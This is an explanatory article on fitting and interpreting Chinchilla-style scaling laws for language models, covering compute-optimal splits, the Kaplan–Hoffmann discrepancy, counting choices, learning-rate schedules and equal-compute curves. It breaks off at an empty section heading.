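# Fitting Chinchilla-style scaling laws, and how far to trust them for over-trained and data-limited models

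## The scaling law and how a training plan is read from it

A scaling law for language models is an empirical formula that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and then use it to plan a large one. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they have to choose between a bigger model and a longer run in advance. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that produced a model called Chinchilla. Many later scaling laws add or change terms in this formula.

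A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and $N$ is the number of parameters. Training runs text through the network and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. $D$ is the number of tokens processed during training.

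The loss, $L$, measures the model's error on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in that text and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the correct token typically gets a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The last quantity is the training compute, $C$, which is the number of additions and multiplications (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the whole run takes.

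### Compute from parameters and tokens

The three inputs hang together through a rule of thumb from an earlier study at OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard design for language models, consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. For one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore costs about $2N$ FLOP. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and for every matrix it needs two products of the same size as the forward one. One of them gives the correction to the matrix itself; the other carries the error signal down to the layer below. That adds $4N$, for a total of $6N$ per token and $6ND$ for the run. (The bottom layer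 has nothing below it and gets away with one product. For the other layers the two-to-one ratio holds as long as training uses large batches, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.)

The $6ND$ rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the context gets longer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that attention overtakes the rest of the model's compute at a context of eight times the model's width, around 64,000 tokens for a large model. The error was small at the shorter contexts of the Chinchilla study. Hoffmann and colleagues counted compute more fully for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 1% below and 10% above $6ND$.

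### The additive law

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has three terms:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. It should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of text, which would leave even a perfect predictor with some loss. The size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the further loss from having only $N$ parameters, however long the training. The data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the further loss from training on only $D$ tokens instead of an unlimited number. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

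The size and data terms shrink slowly as the model and dataset grow. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the model cuts the size term by about a fifth, and halving that term requires a model more than seven times as large.

The form has some theoretical basis. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss of a trained model into the same three parts, then borrowed results about simpler systems that suggest exponents near one half. They used results on two-layer networks for the size term and on the convergence of gradient methods for the data term. Their fit gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The theory motivates the form, but the numbers, and most of the reason to believe them, come from the training runs. Because the terms are added, the law predicts that going from one trillion tokens to two lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a tiny model as for a huge one.

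### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute. Every extra parameter then costs some tokens, because $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this into the additive law leaves a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta}$$

As $N$ grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. Plotted against the logarithm of $N$, the sum is a valley with a single bottom, which lies where the derivative is zero:

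$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1} + \beta B\left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Multiplying by $N$ and writing $D$ for $C/(6N)$ again turns this into a simple condition:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The left side is proportional to the loss that a 1% larger model would save, and the right side to the loss that 1% more tokens would save. If one were greater, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute towards it. Solving for $N$, and then for $D$, gives the compute-optimal plan:

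$$N^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The exponent for model growth has $\beta$ in the numerator, and the exponent for data growth has $\alpha$. This is because when $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the size term shrinks quickly as the model grows, and most of the remaining improvement comes from more data.

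If the two exponents are equal, model and data both grow with the square root of compute, and the ratio $D/N$, the number of tokens per parameter, stays the same at every budget. When they differ, the best ratio drifts as budgets grow:

$$\frac{D^{*}}{N^{*}} = \frac{1}{G^{2}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

A rule such as "20 tokens per parameter" is therefore safe across many budgets only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close. $E$ appears in none of these results, so it affects the predicted loss but not the split between parameters and tokens.

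### The Chinchilla study

In early 2022, developers were using their compute mostly to make models larger. DeepMind had trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI had trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same number. The largest dense model of the time, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. This matched the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, under whose law the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.73}$.

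Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. The first used the training curves of all runs to find the model size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted a power law to those sizes. The second, the equal-compute method, trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, fitted a parabola to loss against size for each budget, and fitted a power law to the minima. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this shortcut has systematic errors. The third, the surface fit, estimated $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together from the final losses of the runs. The best model size grew as $C$ to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so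 by all three methods, the model and the data should grow at roughly the same rate.

At Gopher's budget of $5.76\times10^{23}$ FLOP, the estimates put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. It also had a lower loss on every part of The Pile, a public text collection, but the team trusted this result less because Chinchilla's training data was four times larger and so more likely to include some of the test text.

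Chinchilla's win over Gopher is good evidence that Gopher was too big for its budget. It is much weaker evidence for 20 tokens per parameter in particular, since it compares a ratio of 20 with a ratio of about 1, and a model at 10 or 40 might have beaten Gopher too. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text, and more precise storage of its parameters during training. In the team's tests on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the more precise storage clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and nothing in between.

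### Reading a plan from the fitted numbers

Refitted constants are better for an example than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues printed for the surface fit, because their fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and fitted them again in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI. They obtained an irreducible loss of $E = 1.8172$, coefficients of $A = 482.01$ and $B = 2085.43$, and exponents of $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

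Take Gopher's budget again. The products $\alpha A$ and $\beta B$ are 167.6 and 762.9, so their ratio is 0.2198. Raising this to the power $1/0.7136$ gives $G \approx 0.12$. The exponent for model size is $0.3658/0.7136 \approx 0.513$, and $C/6$ is $9.6\times10^{22}$. The best size is then

$$N^{*} \approx 0.12 \times \left(9.6\times10^{22}\right)^{0.513} \approx 7.2\times10^{10}$$

or about 72 billion parameters. Dividing $C/6$ by this figure leaves 1.33 trillion tokens, about 18 per parameter. That is very nearly the model DeepMind built. The two exponents are close enough that the ratio hardly drifts: a thousandfold increase in compute would take it from 18 to between 15 and 16. The uncertainty in the fit is a good deal larger than this drift, with ratios anywhere from 4 to 40 compatible with the data at $10^{26}$ FLOP and above.

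The formula also predicts the loss for every other plan. The table applies the same constants to five of them and gives compute as a multiple of Gopher's budget.

| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's size | 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| Compute-optimal | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
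| Half the optimal size, same compute | 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.059 | 1.979 |
| Half the optimal size, same loss | 36 billion | 3.3 trillion | 93 | 1.26 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 1.974 |
| A quarter of the optimal size, same loss | 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 | 0.131 | 0.027 | 1.974 |

The small differences in the last column correspond to large differences in compute, because most of each figure is irreducible loss and the rest shrinks very slowly as compute grows. The top two rows differ by only 0.019 nats, but a developer using the optimal split could reach the loss of the Gopher-sized plan with about 53% of the compute.

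Near the optimal model size, loss changes little with size. Halving the model at the same compute quadruples the tokens per parameter and raises the loss by only 0.005 nats, so a developer who wants a smaller model for other reasons can train one with little penalty, up to a point. At a quarter of the optimal size, matching the optimal plan's loss takes four and a half times the compute. At an eighth (9 billion parameters), the size term alone is 0.166, more than the size and data terms combined in the optimal plan, so according to the formula no amount of text would be enough to match that plan's loss.

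### Over-training and repeated data

Developers do have such a reason, because compute-optimal means the lowest loss for a given *training* budget, and training is only part of the compute a model uses. A finished model also uses about $2N$ FLOP for the forward pass on each token it processes. In the table, the half-size model that matches the optimal loss needs 26% more training compute but saves 72 billion FLOP on every token it processes after training. These savings make up for the extra training compute after about two trillion tokens.

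Training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size is called over-training. The term is easily confused with overfitting, which is a rise in loss on unseen text when a model fits its training text too closely. An over-trained model is normally still improving, but a larger model trained with the same compute would have reached a lower loss. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added the cost of serving to the Chinchilla formula and concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. The case for doing so is stronger when the model draws many answers to each question and a correct one is kept, because each extra answer adds to the serving cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that this moves the best plan well outside the range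 of ratios of tokens to parameters that scaling studies usually cover.

Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected published parameter and token counts for 257 base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters had 1,040 training tokens per parameter, around fifty times the Chinchilla ratio. The median was about 6,800 below 1 billion parameters and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, had a median of 1,640 per parameter in use. The sample leaves out developers who don't publish both counts. Czech and colleagues write that training near the compute-optimal point is still common for the very largest models.

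Researchers choose the small runs used to fit a scaling law mainly to find the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The runs therefore cluster around that ratio, and a prediction at 1,000 tokens per parameter is an extrapolation. Sardana and colleagues trained models at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that laws fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of the extra tokens.

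Data repetition means training on the same text more than once. Each full pass is an epoch, and the total $D$ is the number of unique tokens, $U$, times the number of epochs. Developers repeat data because good text is scarce, and Huang and colleagues describe several epochs on the best sources as common practice. Over-training increases the need for repetition, since a 7-billion-parameter model at the median ratio already takes more than 7 trillion tokens.

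The $D$ in the Chinchilla law does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. All the runs used to fit the law covered less than one epoch of data, so every token in them was new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from this limitation. Taken literally, the law predicts the same loss for four epochs on 330 billion unique tokens as for one epoch on 1.33 trillion, and its data term approaches zero even if the training data is a single book repeated indefinitely. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the law to the training loss, which is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text only while the model is seeing the training text for the first time. Chinchilla itself departed slightly from this condition, as its 1.4 trillion training tokens included about 1.2 passes over its main web collection and 3.4 over Wikipedia.

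## How parameters, compute and training recipes are counted

To fit the additive law, researchers have to decide how to measure model size and loss. A parameter count may or may not include the vocabulary embeddings, and an estimate of compute may leave out whole layers. The loss of a small run also depends on how well its training settings suit a model of that size. Such choices led to the best-known disagreement over scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute as about $C^{0.73}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about $C^{0.5}$ in 2022. From the same starting point, a thousandfold increase in compute would give a model almost five times as large under the higher exponent as under the lower one, trained on about a fifth as much text.

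### The 2020 law and its advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a 23-billion-token collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For models with limited data, whose training stops once the loss on held-out text no longer falls, they proposed

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

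with $\alpha_N = 0.076$ and $\alpha_D = 0.103$. The formula has no irreducible loss, so it predicts a loss of zero for an infinitely large model with infinite data. It also carries over less well from one ratio of tokens to parameters to others. In the refits of *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), it explained on average 50% of the variation in loss at ratios outside the fitted ones, against 78% for the Chinchilla formula.

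Their advice on compute came from a different formula, for training on unlimited text:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

A training step is one adjustment of the parameters, which the optimizer makes after processing a batch of text. $S$ is the number of steps a run would need if its batches were very large. Doubling the steps cuts the step term by 41%, while doubling the model cuts the size term by only 5%. The step term therefore soon becomes negligible, and most of any extra compute is better spent on a larger model. Minimizing this formula for a fixed budget gives an exponent of 0.71 for model size. Reading the best sizes directly from the runs gave 0.73:

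$$N^{*} = 1.3\times10^{9}\left(\frac{C_{\min}}{8.64\times10^{19}}\right)^{0.73}$$

Here $C_{\min}$ is the compute the run would use with very small batches. A run uses about twice as much at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues considered a good compromise between speed and compute.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the extra text would go into larger batches, so the number of training steps would hardly change. Training would also stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The paper estimated that a model stopped at that point would need to be 2.7 times as large to match the loss of one trained to within 2% of convergence, but would use 65% less compute.

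At around $10^{20}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule and the refitted Chinchilla law from the previous section agree on a model of about 850 million parameters. At Gopher's budget, the 2020 rule gives about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, while the refitted law gives 72 billion and 1.33 trillion. If the refitted law is right, a developer using its split could match the loss of the 490-billion-parameter model with about 30% of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a general formula for the compute saved by switching between the two rules. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the 2020 recommendation, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

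Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their compute law predicted losses that would eventually fall below what their data law allowed, given how slowly they expected the data to grow. They put the crossing point at about $10^{4}$ petaflop-days, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Their central estimate is about $8.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, only one and a half times Gopher's training compute.

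### Embedding parameters in small models

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens. Its embedding table holds a list of numbers for each token, which the model looks up when that token appears in the input. The last layer (the head) turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many models use the same table for the embedding and the head. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of $N$ and $C$ because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. Hoffmann and colleagues included all parameters in both counts.

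In a 70-billion-parameter model the table is a rounding error, but in a model of a few million parameters it can be most of the total. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what leaving it out does to the exponent. The size of the table is proportional to the model's width, that is, to the length of those lists of numbers. The rest of the model grows with the cube of the width if depth grows in step. This gives

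$$N_{\text{total}} = N + \omega N^{1/3}$$

where $N$ leaves out the embeddings. Pearce and Song estimated $\omega \approx 47{,}500$ from the sizes of the Chinchilla models. The two parts are equal when $N$ is about 10 million.

The effect is clearest in a very small model. Doubling its width roughly doubles its total parameters, since nearly all of them are in the embedding table, but multiplies its non-embedding parameters by eight. Suppose the true rule is to double the text whenever total parameters double. A researcher who ignores the table would then count eight times the parameters and sixteen times the compute, and infer an exponent of $\log 8/\log 16 = 0.75$ when the true exponent is 0.5.

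Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering the sizes in the 2020 study, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes and got an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. The relationship looks like a power law over a limited range of sizes, but it isn't a true one, because the exponent falls towards the Chinchilla value as models grow.

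They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The best model size grew as $C^{0.49}$ when they counted all parameters and as $C^{0.74}$ when they left out the embeddings. Both exponents come from the same runs, so the choice of count alone can produce the whole gap at this scale. These models were tiny, though, and had a context of only 16 tokens.

The same calculation largely explains a mismatch in how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as $C^{-0.057}$, while the Chinchilla constants imply that loss above the irreducible level falls as $C^{-0.155}$ to $C^{-0.178}$. Fitting Kaplan's 2020 formula, which has no irreducible loss, to the artificial curves gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

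### Closing the gap one correction at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approximated the 2020 setup with 16 models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They then corrected one thing at a time and measured the exponent again after each correction. They did more than 900 training runs on OpenWebText2, a text collection that resembles WebText2, and RefinedWeb, a much larger collection of filtered web pages.

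| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

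The starting value is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 at a fixed batch size, then got 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved.

Leaving out the head, the model's last layer, understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Including the head lowered the exponent more than any other single change.

*Warm-up.* The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study the warm-up lasted 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets the warm-up was at least as long as the best run, so small models had to train past their ideal length to finish it. As the budget increased, the best number of tokens therefore grew only slowly, and the best model size appeared to grow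 fast. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

After the warm-up, most schedules lower the learning rate gradually, often along a cosine curve. The 2020 schedule stretched this decay over 131 billion tokens. The best runs in the reproduction all used at most 10 billion tokens, so the learning rate had hardly begun to fall when they ended. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that this mismatch explained the disagreement.

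*Optimizer settings.* The 2020 study used a batch size of about half a million tokens, so the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each model size. They also adjusted how long AdamW, the standard optimizer, averages information from past batches, since small batches are noisier and need a longer average. With these changes and a constant learning rate, the exponent was about 0.5, and the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's.

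They also kept the tuned settings but went back to leaving the last layer out of the count and using the long warm-up. The exponent rose to 0.717, close to the published 0.73.

### How far the two explanations agree

The embedding parameters in one account are largely the same as the last layer in the other. When a model uses a single table for both the embedding and the last layer, as the 2020 models probably did, both accounts have the same number of missing parameters. Learning-rate decay is not the main cause in either account. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, a constant learning rate and separate cosine schedules both gave an exponent of 0.49 when they tuned the learning rate for each model. A single untuned rate gave 0.58.

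The two studies differ on how much of the gap counting explains. Pearce and Song reach or overshoot 0.73 by counting alone, which leaves nothing for warm-up to explain. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting removes between 38% and 48% of the gap, depending on the text collection, and warm-up and tuning each remove about half of the rest. These shares would probably change if the corrections were made in a different order. Porian and colleagues' result is the better guide to what happened in 2020, because it comes from real runs with roughly the compute of the original study. Pearce and Song's simulation assumes that every run was equally well trained, and their experiments used about a thousandth of the compute. Pearce and Song regard the two studies as complementary and accept that warm-up and other differences probably played a smaller part.

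In the stepwise study, Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the result towards that ratio. They argue that any such effect is small because the untuned settings favored long runs, which therefore had the least to gain from tuning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation that the 2020 result came from extrapolating from the early, non-converged part of training.

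All of these errors shrink as models grow, because the last layer takes up a smaller share of the compute, a fixed warm-up takes up a smaller share of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer settings. But a scaling law is fitted to small runs and then extrapolated, so errors in the smallest runs change its slope and distort its predictions most for the largest models.

### Learning-rate schedules and mid-run checkpoints

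With a cosine schedule, a model's loss partway through training is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point, because much of the improvement comes as the learning rate falls. A single run therefore can't give reliable losses for several training lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss was clearly higher once the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. For their first method, they therefore trained each model from scratch at four different lengths.

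*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that needs less compute. The learning rate stays constant for most of the run, then falls to zero over the last fifth, called the cooldown. On a 210-million-parameter model, the final loss almost exactly matched that of a well-tuned cosine schedule. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had nearly the same average benchmark score with either schedule (46.20 and 46.26).

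With this schedule, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from the middle of a run) becomes usable after its own short cooldown, so one long run per model size can replace several. Hägele and colleagues trained models of 33 to 360 million parameters to 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter both ways, and the cooldown version reached the same losses with half the compute. They estimated that it would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla runs from $5.59\times10^{23}$ to $2.36\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

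Learning-rate decay has a large effect on the loss but little effect on the exponent. If skipping decay raises the loss by a similar amount for every model size at a given budget, the whole equal-compute curve moves up and its lowest point stays at the same model size. Skipping decay is therefore tolerable in a study that only looks for the best model size, but it distorts the constants in a fit of the full loss formula. Porian and colleagues found that the benefit of decay grew with compute, so the extra loss would not be a fixed offset.

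In their tuned runs, the lowest loss at each compute budget followed a smooth curve that correctly predicted the loss of a larger run, at $8\times10^{19}$ FLOP. The curves from the other setups extrapolated poorly, which suggests that an irregular trend can be a sign of badly tuned runs.

### Batch size, weight decay and data quality

The best optimizer settings depend on the length of the run as well as the size of the model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for a given model and number of training tokens, the best weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, rises in proportion to the batch size. The best balance between weight decay, learning rate and batch size follows a power law in the number of tokens per parameter. The best batch size grows with the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size.

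Porian and colleagues expressed the best batch size as a function of model size. But they tuned at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, where model and data grow together, so their runs could not separate the effects of the two. This matters when the ratio varies, because a recipe tuned at 20 tokens per parameter is unlikely to be the best one at 1,000. If a study uses the same recipe throughout, the losses at the extreme ratios will be too high, and the excess will be fitted as if it came from the model or the data.

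The training text also seems to affect the exponent, though there is less evidence for this. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute method on two other datasets and obtained 0.50 for C4, a web collection, and 0.53 for computer code. In 2024 DeepSeek fitted scaling laws for its model DeepSeek LLM, using eight compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) gives the resulting exponents as 0.524 for model size and 0.476 for data. On OpenWebText2, DeepSeek obtained 0.578 for model size. Its researchers attribute the difference to text quality and argue that with cleaner text, more of the compute should go into the model.

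Porian and colleagues obtained 0.518 on the same dataset and suggest a different reason. OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens, so the DeepSeek runs probably repeated some of it. When compute increases a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.578 instead of 0.524 would halve the best number of tokens per parameter. That difference matters to a developer, but it is much smaller than the one between the 2020 and 2022 laws.

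### Ambiguous parameter counts in the Chinchilla study

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts reported in the Chinchilla paper do not match the model dimensions it lists. They applied a standard parameter-count formula to the depth, width and other dimensions of 50 models. The result differed from the reported count for all 50, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula, with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four, matched 44 of the 50.

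Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted the additive law with each of the three sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the reported counts and about 0.6 with the standard formula. The correction may therefore make the ratio slightly more stable, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

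This robustness arises mostly because multiplying every parameter count by the same factor $c$ changes only $A$ in the term $A/N^{\alpha}$, to $Ac^{\alpha}$, and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. The actual errors were close to uniform, ranging from 3.6% to 15.2% across models whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 300.

An error of the same absolute size in every model's parameter count is much more damaging. Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every count by up to 40 million in either direction, when the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. The fitted $\alpha$ ranged from 0.20 after the largest subtraction to 0.48 after the largest addition, while $\beta$ showed no clear trend. With $\beta$ near 0.37, this would move the exponent for the best model size from about 0.65 to 0.43. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly like subtracting a constant, which would raise the exponent, and this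 agrees with the high exponent in the 2020 study.

The ambiguity in the published parameter counts therefore does not undermine the Chinchilla result. Schaeffer and colleagues go further and say that their findings should give developers renewed confidence in Chinchilla as a guide. Their tests support this only in part, because they changed only $N$. The runs, the measured losses and the additive formula stayed the same, so the tests would not have revealed a flaw in any of them. The best ratio at large budgets also remains very uncertain.

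### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the many blocks, called experts, so $N$ could mean either the total parameter count or the active count, which covers only the parameters a given token uses. Compute depends on the active count, so $C \approx 6ND$ holds when $N$ is that count. The total count still matters for the loss, because the experts that one token doesn't use store what the model has learned for other tokens.

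If a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, is trained on 2 trillion tokens, it has 20 tokens per total parameter, which matches the Chinchilla ratio, and 200 per active parameter, which would make it heavily over-trained. Neither label means much, because the Chinchilla ratio comes from dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters.

If all the models in a study have the same proportion of active parameters, choosing between the total and active counts only rescales $N$ and doesn't change the exponents. If the proportion falls as the models grow, the total count rises faster than the active count, and the fitted $\alpha$ depends on which one the researcher used. To describe these models fully, the formula needs the proportion of active parameters as a variable in addition to $N$ and $D$.

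In early work on these models, Clark and colleagues (2022) modeled the loss as a function of model size and number of experts, and found that adding experts helps less as models get larger. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, as in the 2020 study. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that this may have understated the benefit of experts.

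## Finding the best model size with equal-compute curves

Once the counting and the training recipe are settled, a researcher has to estimate the best model size from a few dozen losses. Of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried in the Chinchilla study, the equal-compute method has probably become the most widely used.

### The procedure

1. Choose several compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP.
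2. At each budget, train models of several sizes. The size determines the number of tokens, $D = C/(6N)$, and the learning-rate schedule should end when the run does. The sizes have to range widely enough to show a clear minimum.
3. For each budget, fit a parabola to the final losses, $L = p(\log N)^2 + q\log N + r$. Its lowest point, at $\log N^{*} = -q/(2p)$, is the estimated best size, and $D^{*} = C/(6N^{*})$ is the matching number of tokens.
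4. Plot $\log N^{*}$ against $\log C$, fit a straight line and extend it to the budget of the planned model.

The slope of the line is the exponent for model size. An error in the intercept multiplies every predicted model size by the same factor, while an error in the slope causes a larger prediction error the further the line is extended. When Hoffmann and colleagues refitted random subsets containing 80% of their data, the middle 80% of the slopes lay between 0.46 and 0.53. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, slopes at the two ends of that range give model sizes that differ by a factor of about 1.6.

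### Why the method spread

Every step of the equal-compute method is an ordinary least-squares fit with an exact solution. The surface fit needs a nonlinear optimizer, which can stop early or settle on a poor solution, as it did in the Chinchilla study. The equal-compute method avoids that risk, and anyone can check the result by looking at the curves, but it doesn't produce the full loss formula. Although it looks simpler, it also requires more fitted numbers, with 29 for nine budgets (three per parabola and two for the line) compared with five for the surface.

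Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among the method's users, and some of the studies they list concern health records, DNA and Atari games. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the method to diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly one token after another, and found exponents of 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data. By that estimate, an earlier diffusion model, LLaDA, should have had 15 billion parameters and been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, instead of 8 billion and 2.3 trillion.

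Few studies test the extrapolation with a larger run. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) did so for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The researchers fitted their scaling law to runs with budgets up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, then trained one model at $10^{20}$. They predicted a loss of 2.74 nats and measured 2.76. The loss prediction was good, but the run is a weak test of the predicted size because somewhat larger or smaller models would have had almost the same loss.

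Czech and colleagues tested the method on simulated runs with realistic noise, under conditions in which the parabola has no bias. The variance of the estimated exponent was still about eight times that of a surface fit, despite the method's reputation for needing few runs. Each parabola uses only the runs at its own budget, whereas the surface fit uses all of them together.

### The envelope of training curves

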